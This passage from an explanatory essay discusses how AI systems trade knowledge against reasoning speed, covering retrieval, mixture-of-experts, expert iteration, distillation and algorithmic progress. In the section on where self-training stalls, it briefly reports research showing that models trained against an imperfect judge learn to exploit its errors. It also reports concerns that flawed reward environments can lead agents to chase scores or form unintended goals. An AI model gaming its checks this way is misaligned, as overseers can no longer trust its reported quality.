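In the example, the left side can never exceed 980 milliseconds, while the right side grows with every new rule. With more than 2,450 rules, the program is slower than it would be with none.

Francis and Ram compared this with a program that stores whole solutions to past problems, searches once at the start for a similar case, and then adapts the old solution. With the same figures, finding the right case among 5,000 would take 100 milliseconds. If adapting it took 20 steps, the total would be 120 milliseconds instead of 2,020, and the program could store 49,000 cases before it became as slow as a program with no experience. The number of times a system has to search its memory therefore matters as much as the amount stored there.

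### Forgetting or checking faster

Discarding rules works because programs use many of them rarely or never. Kennedy and De Jong studied Soar, a problem solver that normally kept everything it learned. In three domains, it used 46% to 58% of its rules at least once, and at most a quarter of them more than ten times. An earlier experiment found that even forgetting at random could help.

Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, objected that forgetting avoids the slowdown only by preventing a system from learning very much, and looked instead for a faster way to check the rules. In a set of Soar programs that each learned at least 100,000 rules, the best existing method took time proportional to the number of rules, even though it tested a condition only once when several rules shared it. Doorenbos's version also skipped much of the work on rules that could not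 yet apply. Doorenbos's *Combining Left and Right Unlinking* reports that, with this change, five of seven programs learned more than 100,000 rules without a significant rise in checking time. Kim and Rosenbloom's *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* mentions later systems with over a million rules, in which the computation needed grew more slowly than the number of rules.

Kim and Rosenbloom studied a second cause of the slowdown, individual rules that took longer to check than the reasoning they replaced. They found that Soar's original reasoning used hints about which paths to try first, but Soar dropped these hints when it turned a solution into a rule. Checking the rule could therefore involve exploring paths that the original reasoning had skipped. They proved that if Soar kept the hints, using a rule would never take more work than the reasoning behind it.

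These programs had been well short of the best possible trade-off between knowledge and speed, since better engineering gave them more knowledge with little or no loss of speed. The remedies were incomplete because, as Kennedy and De Jong point out, faster checking does not help if the extra rules also give the program more options to consider at each step. PRODIGY's rules only restated what it could already have worked out, so these experiments are better evidence of how much storing shortcuts slows a program than of how much learning new subjects would.

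### Three facts about a lawyer

People show a milder version of the same slowdown, called the fan effect. In an experiment that the psychologist John Anderson published in 1974, people memorised sentences that each put a person in a place, such as a lawyer in a park. Some of the people and places appeared in one sentence, others in two or three. Participants then had to say whether they had learned a given sentence. They took about 1.1 seconds if its person and place appeared in no other sentence, and nearly 1.4 seconds if each appeared in three. Anderson proposed that thinking of the lawyer activates everything a person has learned about the lawyer, and that a limited amount of activation is divided among these facts, so each fact takes longer to retrieve when there are more of them.

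A historian who knows 5,000 facts about Napoleon can still answer questions about him reasonably quickly, and later experiments found two reasons why. Extra facts about a person did little to slow people down if they all belonged to one familiar scene, such as the launch of a ship. But the slowdown returned when the false sentences also fitted the scene, because people then had to recall the exact sentence and could no longer just judge whether it sounded right. Experts therefore avoid the slowdown partly by organising what they know and partly by answering many questions without retrieving a particular fact.

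### How many facts fit in a model

A language model's knowledge is spread over its parameters, and the model does not check its facts one by one. An ordinary "dense" model uses all of its parameters to process every token, so the computation that broader knowledge requires depends on how many parameters a fact needs.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge a model can store by training models on artificial collections of facts, which contained a known amount of information. Each fact had three parts, like "USA, capital, Washington D.C." Information is measured in bits. Picking one of two equally likely possibilities takes one bit, and picking one of 1,024 takes ten. The models could store at most about two bits per parameter, and this held even when each parameter took up only eight bits of memory. At that rate, a model with seven billion parameters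 can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

A date of birth that could be any day in the last 200 years has about 73,000 possible values, so storing it takes about 16 bits, or eight parameters at two bits per parameter. A model that stored the dates of birth of a billion people would need eight billion parameters for the dates alone. A dense model needs about twice as many parameters to store twice as many facts. That doubles the arithmetic for every token and, by the square-root rule, makes each token take about 1.4 times as long, even when the model is solving a problem that involves none of those facts.

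Other experiments give somewhat different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a database with over 100 million entries. Morris and colleagues also found that models memorised their training data until they ran out of room and only then began to learn general patterns. So limited storage can help, because a model that can't memorise every example has to find rules that cover many of them.

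### More parameters or more text

Developers also choose between knowledge and reasoning when they decide how large to make a model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, so with a fixed number of operations, a model twice as large can train on only half as much text. For instance, 3 × 10²¹ operations can train a model with 2.5 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, or one with 5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens.

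Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested whether the best choice depends on the skill. They trained models with 40 million to eight billion parameters on nine budgets, the largest of which was the one in this example. They measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answers on tests of factual knowledge and of programming, using programming as a stand-in for reasoning. Larger models trained on less data did better on factual knowledge, while smaller models trained on more data did better on programming.

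The training text could have caused this difference, since 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% contained code. Roberts and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on their smallest budget with different proportions. Giving a skill a larger share of the text raised the best model size for that skill. But when each skill had the same share, the best model size was still larger for knowledge. They attribute this to facts being harder to compress than code, because a rule of a programming language applies to millions of programs, while knowing one country's capital doesn't help with another's.

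The conflict looks mild for large models. On the smallest budget, the best size could differ by almost 50% depending on which text the researchers used to judge the models. On the three largest budgets, the difference was much smaller, though still more than 10%. A model that is 10% too large or too small for one skill is usually only slightly worse at it, because results change slowly near the best size. Even the largest of these budgets was small for a commercial model, and programming tests capture only part of reasoning. The experiment also didn't test the effect of letting a finished model think for longer.

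### Using part of a large model

A mixture-of-experts model can hold more knowledge without doing more arithmetic for each token. In some or all of its layers, many blocks of parameters, called experts, replace a single large one. For each token, a small component called a router scores every expert, and the software runs only the few with the highest scores and combines their results. Despite their name, the experts rarely correspond to subjects such as law or chemistry. Training determines which experts process which tokens.

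DeepSeek-V3, an open model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It therefore performs about 74 billion operations per token, whereas a dense model of the same size would need 1.3 trillion. With the same amount of arithmetic, it can write 18 times as many tokens of reasoning as the dense model.

The extra parameters help more with knowledge than with reasoning. In 2024 Samy Jelassi and colleagues added experts while keeping the number of parameters used for each token constant. The models kept getting better at memorising, but their reasoning stopped improving. The researchers also proved that a model with experts of a certain width cannot solve some problems about networks of connected points, however many experts it has, while a slightly wider dense model can solve them easily. This makes sense if a fact can be stored in one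 expert and used only when it is relevant, while a difficult step of reasoning has to combine many pieces of information at once and so depends on how much computation the model can do at that step.

The design also takes a lot of memory, because any token might use any of the experts, so the chips have to hold them all. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight H100 chips.

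### Looking facts up

A system can also keep its facts outside the model, much as Good imagined a separate, slower information store in 1965. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. DeepMind's 2021 research model RETRO, which could retrieve passages from a database of two trillion tokens, predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with one twenty-fifth as many parameters.

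Retrieval resembles the program that looked for a similar case once instead of checking every rule at every step. The model spends time on a fact only when it needs it, but it then has to read the passage. Suppose a dense model with 70 billion parameters can answer a question from memory in 1,000 tokens, while a model with seven billion has to look up the facts. The larger model uses 140 trillion operations. The smaller one uses 14 billion for each token it reads or writes, so with the same 140 trillion it can read 9,000 tokens of documents and write a 1,000-token answer. If it needs to read more than that, the larger model uses fewer operations.

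Searching for information also delays the answer. A model can process a passage much faster than it can write one, because all the words are already there and the chips can work on them in parallel. But the search itself takes time, and the delays add up when each search depends on the result of the last. Twenty such searches of one second each add 20 seconds to an answer, however fast the model writes. The passages also take up space in the limited amount of text that a model can process at once, and irrelevant ones can make its answer worse.

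Retrieval requires a system to know what to look for, and this drawback is the hardest to measure. A biologist who has never heard of a theorem will not search for it, even if it would solve their problem. Retrieval is therefore a good substitute for memorised details, such as the melting point of an alloy, but a weaker one for the general knowledge needed to judge which details might matter.

### Predicting text and solving problems

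One model can score far higher than another on a test of knowledge and far lower on a test of reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025, the company reported that it answered 62.5% of a set of short factual questions correctly, while o3-mini, a small model trained to reason, answered 15%. On a mathematics competition for school students, GPT-4.5 scored 37% and o3-mini 87%. The two models differed in both size and training, so this was not a controlled comparison.

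OpenAI and Anthropic discussed this gap in a public exchange in late 2026 about how to measure AI progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. This measure, called pretraining loss or log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in a text it had not seen before. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

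Pachocki argues that new abilities appear as the loss falls. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and models below 0.8 have brought major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. On this view, later training mostly draws out abilities the model already has. In a passage quoted in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges a large gap in the measure. Reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable but does not lower its perplexity.

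Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers this gap serious. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The last column is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to measure general capability.

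| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason, scored 22 points higher. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss (prediction error), while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable, so a limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Kaplan also warns that such a limit could lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning.

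These figures show that developers can make a model much better at solving problems without first making it better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning could still have damaged some of the model's knowledge, and the figures can't rule this out because the prediction loss was measured before that training. Better prediction also helps with solving problems, since GPT-4.5 scored ten points more than GPT-4o and neither was a reasoning model.

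OpenAI seems to have used the two methods at different times. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all the progress between them came from reasoning and from training done after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and loss fell a lot between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

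Better pretraining may also reduce how much reasoning a model has to write down. According to IT之家, Kaplan accepts that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning internally. By the square-root rule, a dense model four times as large takes about twice as long per token. If it solves a problem in a third as many tokens, it still finishes in about two thirds of the time.

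## Turning slow thinking into fast skill

A model can sometimes learn to do in a few steps what used to take many, much as a pianist slowly works out the fingering of a hard passage, practises it and then plays it at full speed. This offers a way around the trade-off between a fast answer and a good one. The system thinks slowly about many problems, keeps the good answers and trains itself to give them quickly. The improved system then does the next round of slow thinking. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber named this method expert iteration in 2017 and used it to teach a program the board game Hex. Jones later used the same game to measure how far training can replace search.

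### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind published a much stronger example the same year. Its Go program, AlphaGo Zero, had a neural network that looked at a position once and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. This was the program's fast judgement. Its slow thinking was a search that ran about 1,600 passes before each move. One round of training had four steps:

1. Each pass of the search follows a line of play until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the result goes into a running average for every move along the line.
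2. Later passes favour moves with a high average, along with moves that the network rated highly but the search has rarely tried. The passes gradually concentrate on the best moves.
3. The program chooses its move according to how many passes each one received, and plays the whole game against itself in this way.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's shares of passes, and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result.

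Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but the search finds that the move captures a large group of stones and spends 1,200 of the 1,600 passes on it. Training then pushes the network's probability for that move towards 75%. When a similar position comes up again, the search starts with that move and can use its passes to look further ahead.

The network started with random parameters and saw no human games. DeepMind reported these ratings after 40 days of training and 29 million games of self-play:

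| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Fan used 176 graphics chips to search. By the rating formula, AlphaGo Zero's network would score about 37% against it without looking ahead at all, so training had turned most of an older program's slow thinking into fast skill. Slow thinking was still far better, since the same formula gives the network about one win in 200,000 games against the full AlphaGo Zero program, which also searches. Expert iteration had improved both the fast and the slow player without closing the gap between them.

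### Reasoning with an answer key

A language model can attempt a problem many times, although it can't search through written reasoning as neatly as a Go program searches through moves. If the problem has a known answer, software can check which attempts succeeded. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a simple version of this method, which it used to train a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems.

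The model writes a group of answers to each problem, for example 16. The software gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, without anyone having to show the model how to reason.

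On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised it to 86.7%, so extra thinking still helped after training, as it did in Go.

However, R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, so the training made each attempt slower as well as much more likely to succeed. Developers can shorten the reasoning with further training, as Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, did with Kimi k1.5 in the same month. The version that reasoned at length solved 77.5% of the AIME problems, and a version trained to be brief solved 60.8% with about 3,300 tokens per answer. The brief version kept most of the gain over ordinary chat models of the time, such as GPT-4o, which solved around 10%.

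The method spread quickly because it was a cheap way to improve a model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used less pretraining computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, after researchers found cheaper ways to turn computation into performance. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared.

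### Copying a skill into a smaller model

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the output of a large one (the teacher). DeepSeek used R1, the finished successor to R1-Zero, to help produce about 800,000 examples, and trained several smaller open models to imitate them. The last column of the table gives a calculated upper limit for one stream of text on a single chip that reads 3.5 trillion bytes a second, like the one in the earlier example.

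| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | Parameters used per token | Memory | Tokens per second, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 37 billion | 671 GB | too large for one chip |
| 32-billion student | 72.6% | 32 billion | 64 GB | 55 |
| 14-billion student | 69.7% | 14 billion | 28 GB | 125 |
| 7-billion student | 55.5% | 7 billion | 14 GB | 250 |
| 1.5-billion student | 28.9% | 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 1,170 |

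The largest student does almost as much arithmetic per token as its teacher, so it mainly saves memory. The 14-billion-parameter student needs less than half the arithmetic and loses about ten points. The score drops quickly below that size.

For comparison, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in early 2025 that a standard 32-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 27% of these problems. They raised this to 50% by training it on only 1,000 worked solutions, and to 57% when software also made it keep thinking. So few examples can hardly have taught the model much mathematics, so they probably trained it to reason for longer using what it had already learned.

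DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning without a teacher on a 32-billion-parameter model. It reached 47%, against 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. The small model could evidently learn methods that it had not found on its own. Alibaba reported a similar result for its eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 in May 2025. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the AIME problems from 55% to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of chip time. Starting from the same 55%, having a larger model grade the smaller one's own attempts token by token raised the score to 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

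Distillation therefore lets a developer build one large, slow model and then sell or use much faster ones. It also helps competitors. In *What I learned this week*, the podcaster Dwarkesh guesses that a trillion tokens might be enough to capture most of a leading model's skill, but admits to having no idea whether that is the right number. A trillion tokens would cost $25 million at the price of Claude Opus 4.6. Developers have responded by hiding their models' reasoning, but a company that builds a coding product on someone else's model still sees the final code each customer accepts, and can train its own model to produce that code straight away.

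### Where the method stalls

Each round depends on slow thinking being better than fast thinking. If search adds 600 rating points to a network and training transfers half of the gain, the network improves by 300 points. Once search adds only 100 points, the same training yields 50. With language models, the learning signal disappears if every attempt at a problem fails or every attempt succeeds, because all the attempts then receive the same reward.

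| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that 16 attempts include both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 15% |

A model therefore learns most from problems it can already solve some of the time. As it improves, its developers have to keep finding harder problems.

The system must also recognise good answers. In Go, the rules determine who won. In mathematics, a computer can check each line of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Google DeepMind used this to train AlphaProof, which solved three problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Most work has no such check, and an unreliable one does the most harm on hard problems, where few of the model's answers are right. Suppose a model trains on the answers a checker accepts, and the checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.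 If half of the model's answers are right, about 90% of the accepted answers are right. If only 2% are right, about 84% of the accepted answers are wrong.

Training can also teach a model to exploit the checker's errors. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022 by training language models to score highly with an imperfect automatic judge. The judge's scores kept rising, while the real quality of the answers rose at first and then fell. IT之家 reports that Kaplan has a related worry about current models, that flawed reward environments can lead AI agents to chase scores or develop goals their developers did not intend.

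Progress seems uneven in the way we would expect if it depended on what developers train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests a computer can mark favour clear-cut tasks, and so overstate how well AI handles messy work inside companies.

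OpenAI's data on its own research agents fit this only partly. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, which are hard to mark. But they succeeded at an estimated 69% of communication tasks, also hard to mark, and at only 25% of tasks that involved writing software to run models. How hard a task is to learn therefore depends on more than whether a computer can check the result.

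Finally, the faster system must have the capacity for the skill. A model does a limited amount of computation per token, so it may be unable to compress a long calculation into an immediate answer. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Meta, 2024) tested this by training a model to give the results of its slow reasoning without writing out the steps. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, accuracy without written steps rose from 30% to 98%. On school arithmetic problems it stayed below 10%, although the model could solve more than half of them with written steps.

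The limit was partly due to the training method. Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber, also in 2024, removed the written steps a few at a time during training instead of all at once. A very small model learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy and no written working, while ordinary training failed beyond four digits. With the same technique, a seven-billion-parameter model solved more than half of a set of school arithmetic problems without writing any steps. Some skills that seem to need too many steps for a fast system may only need a better training method.

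### New abilities or more dependable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after this training, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when given dozens or hundreds.

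A made-up example with ten problems shows how this can happen. The original model has a 10% chance of solving each one. Training raises the chance to 90% on eight problems and lowers it to zero on the other two. With one attempt per problem, the original model solves 10% on average and the trained model 72%. With 50 attempts, the original solves 99.5% and the trained model 80%. Training has made the model much more dependable, but the model can no longer solve two problems it used to solve occasionally.

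Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds can overstate the original model's ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would find the right answer to 64% of the problems. Yue and colleagues read some of the original models' correct answers to very hard problems and found sound reasoning in most of them, so luck does not explain the whole result. Alibaba's figures agree with theirs. Reinforcement learning left the share of problems that Qwen3 solved at least once in 64 attempts at 90%, while learning from the larger model raised it to 93.3%.

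Longer and more varied training can produce a different result. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on 136,000 varied problems. It learned to solve some logic puzzles that the original model had failed on every attempt. Greater dependability alone is unlikely to explain this, though the original model had probably been trained on few puzzles of those types.

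OpenAI's experience with open problems in mathematics suggests that the base model matters a great deal. The company had been giving such problems to its models for over a year, and the groundbreaking results began only when it moved to a base model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Pachocki credits the better base model, but thezvi replies that many things were improving at the same time, so the base model may not have been the cause.

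In practice, the distinction between new abilities and more dependable ones matters less than it seems to, because a model that has only become more dependable can complete work that was previously out of its reach. A project with 50 steps, all of which must succeed, succeeds 0.5% of the time if each step is 90% reliable and 61% of the time if each is 99% reliable. The distinction matters more over many rounds of training. If training only makes a model produce solutions it already finds more often, the method will run out of solutions to reinforce unless something else, such as better pretraining, supplies new ones.

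### Drafts and checks

Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large one checks them, makes the large model faster without teaching it anything. The rule for keeping drafted tokens preserves the quality of the output. If the large model gives a token probability p and the small one gives it q, the software accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. After a rejection, it picks a replacement from the tokens that the small model rated less likely than the large model did.

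Suppose the next word must be "cat" or "dog". The large model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the small model gives them 80% and 20%. The small model drafts "cat" 80% of the time, and the software accepts three quarters of those drafts, so "cat" appears 60% of the time. The software replaces the rejected quarter with "dog", which adds 20% to the 20% that the small model drafted, all of which the software accepts, so "dog" appears 40% of the time. These frequencies exactly match the large model's probabilities, and the software accepted 80% of the drafts.

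Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias worked out the gain in speed in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2023). Let a be the share of drafted tokens that the software accepts, g the number drafted at a time, and c the time the small model takes per token as a fraction of the large model's. Each check also yields one token from the large model itself, so if acceptances are independent,

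speed-up = (1 − a^(g+1)) / ((1 − a)(1 + gc)).

The table assumes that the small model takes a twentieth of the time.

| Tokens drafted at a time | Speed-up if 80% are accepted | Speed-up if 50% are accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Drafting more tokens helps only up to a point, because everything after the first rejected token is discarded. Even if the small model took no time to run, the speed-up could never exceed 1/(1 − a), or five times when the acceptance rate a is 80%. Leviathan and colleagues measured gains of two to three times. Distillation can raise a, since a student trained to imitate the large model correctly guesses its next token more often.

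Speculative decoding relies on idle arithmetic units. When a company serves many users at once, those units are already busy, and checking tokens that may be thrown away takes capacity from other users. The technique is therefore most useful to someone who wants one fast stream.

### Saving long thought for hard questions

A system can also avoid part of the trade-off by varying its effort. Suppose 80 of 100 questions are easy and need 500 tokens each, and the other 20 need 10,000. A model that always writes 10,000 tokens uses a million. One that matches its effort to the question uses 240,000 and gives the same answers, most of them 20 times sooner. It could also use the full million, with 48,000 tokens for each hard question. People who can choose when to stop have the same advantage in the drift-diffusion model.

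Snell and colleagues, who compared extra thinking with larger models, found that adjusting the method to a problem's difficulty could be about four times as efficient as sampling many answers and picking the best. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) presented a commercial version of this idea, a system that decides when to answer quickly and when to think longer.

The weakness is that the system has to judge how hard a question is before solving it. The day after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the component that switched between the two modes had failed for much of the previous day, making the model seem far less intelligent than it was. A hard question that looks easy will also get a quick wrong answer, and the user may not notice. Models that decide while reasoning whether to continue can correct some of these mistakes, because they learn more about the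 problem as they work.

### How fast the frontier has moved

These methods, along with better model designs and training data, reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers have measured the rate of this reduction in several ways.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the computation needed to train a network to recognise images as well as a well-known 2012 model fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given accuracy at predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months is almost a threefold reduction each year. If the same factor applied to running a model, the hypothetical machine with 1,000 units of computation could increase both its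 size and its number of steps by about 70% a year without new chips.

Progress has been faster in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in the shortest time on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive records since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain in around two years. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, the whole improvement would have taken about 5,600 hours, or three years of full-time work for one person, though the early gains were probably easier. Contestants can fit their methods closely to one small task, so the same ideas may help less elsewhere.

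The gains depend on model size more than these averages suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued that most of the gain in language models between 2012 and 2023 came from methods that save more computation in larger models, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Small models had improved far more slowly. Progress at the frontier may therefore have been fast partly because developers kept building larger models, and it might slow if they stopped.

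Copying an ability is also easier than reaching it first. The forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* considers the yearly fall in the computation needed to match an existing model, and the rate in its title is 20 times Ho and colleagues' estimate. A reader objected that the method was unreliable because individual results ranged from 1.15 to more than 19,000. The reader also said that catching up with a leading model is different from catching up with a weaker one. Distillation probably contributes to the high figure, but it can't help a developer who has no better model to learn from.

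Recent training budgets also point to large gains at the frontier. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2022. Most of the 2026 Claude models are therefore much more capable than GPT-4 but used at most about five times as much computation.

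### A break in OpenAI's figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published how well 13 of its base models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict text from its own codebase. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that prediction loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for this speed-up as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

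Going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, although Pachocki does not know which ones.

A sevenfold change in this slope does not mean that training became seven times as efficient. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that each 10% reduction in loss took about eight times as much computation. By that rule, a model with a loss of 0.80 would need less than twice the computation to lower it by 0.022, but nearly 80 times as much to lower it by 0.156. More chips, better methods or both could produce the larger improvement. These figures are rough, because the rule came from different text and nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach on OpenAI's code.

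OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. gw (2026) similarly argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once while using computing capacity it had not yet exploited. If gw is right, much of the steep drop is OpenAI catching up. thezvi also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, but doubts this explanation.

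Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Techkoll also reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a similar speed-up. METR's researchers suggest that OpenAI's earlier progress came from models learning to make better use of long reasoning, which pretraining loss does not measure. If so, overall ability rose fairly steadily while the source of the gains changed from deeper reasoning to better base models.

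Measures of finished models show a smaller acceleration. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that the abilities of Anthropic's models are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused most of this. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests a different cause. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The two companies might have had the same one-time speed-up at different times.

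If the gains came from a backlog of research and a method that each company adopts only once, progress in 2027 should hold at its new pace or slow down as the backlog runs out. If AI's own contributions are driving the gains, the pace should keep rising as the models improve.

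## One fast mind or many working together

The trade-offs described so far limit a single model writing a single stream of text, and Kelly's and Hoel's objection likewise concerns what one mind can be. But a self-improvement loop only needs to produce a better successor, which a thousand copies of a model, or a mixture of different models, could build together. Hoel's case for specialists even supports using a team, because a team can be good at many things when each member is good at only one. Whether a team avoids the trade-offs depends on how a developer divides the chips among its members and how well the members can divide the work.

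### Dividing the chips

All the copies share one stock of computation. If every chip is busy,

computation per second = copies × tokens per second per copy × computation per token.

The last factor depends mainly on model size, so it roughly corresponds to breadth. If the left side is fixed, raising one factor on the right requires lowering another. Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs dense models that use two operations per parameter for each token.

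| Choice | Parameters | Tokens per second per copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large models | 1 trillion | 50 | 10,000 |
| Medium models | 100 billion | 50 | 100,000 |
| Fast medium models | 100 billion | 500 | 10,000 |
| Small models | 10 billion | 50 | 1,000,000 |

In practice, running each copy faster reduces the number of copies by more than this. In the earlier example, a group of 25 chips could run a 70-billion-parameter model for 1,400 users at 50 tokens a second, or for one user at 240 tokens a second. A developer with 1,000 of those chips has 40 such groups.

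| Tokens per second per copy | Copies | Tokens per second from all copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56,000 | 2,800,000 |
| 95 | 22,400 | 2,100,000 |
| 174 | 5,600 | 970,000 |
| 240 | 40 | 9,600 |

Raising each copy's speed from 50 to 174 tokens a second reduces the total output of all copies by about 65%, and raising it further to 240 removes 99% of what is left. A developer who wants the most text will run many slow copies, but that text is useful only if the work can be split between them.

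### The part that nobody can share

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from splitting up a job. Let p be the share of the job that workers can do in parallel, measured by the time one worker would take, and let s be the factor by which the group speeds up that share. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If a tenth of the work is serial, the parallel fraction p is 0.9. Ten workers then finish 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand finish 9.9 times as fast. No number of workers reaches a tenfold gain, because a ten-hour job with one serial hour always takes more than an hour.

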